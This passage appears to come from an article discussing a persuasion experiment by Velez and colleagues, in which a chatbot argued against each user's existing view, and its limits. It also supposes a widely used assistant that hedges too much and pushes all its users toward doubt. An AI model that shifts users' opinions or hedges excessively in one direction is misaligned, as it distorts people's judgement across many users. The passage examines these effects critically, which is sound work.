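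Small shifts can matter if they are all in the same direction, because they don't cancel out when people vote or pool their estimates. Velez and colleagues had their chatbot oppose each user's existing view, so it pushed people in different directions, whereas a widely used assistant that hedged too much would push all its users towards doubt. The experiment can't show how eight weeks with such an assistant would affect them. It measured opinions about one policy, and did not test whether people had become better or worse at judging their own certainty, checked fewer answers, or said "I don't know" more often.
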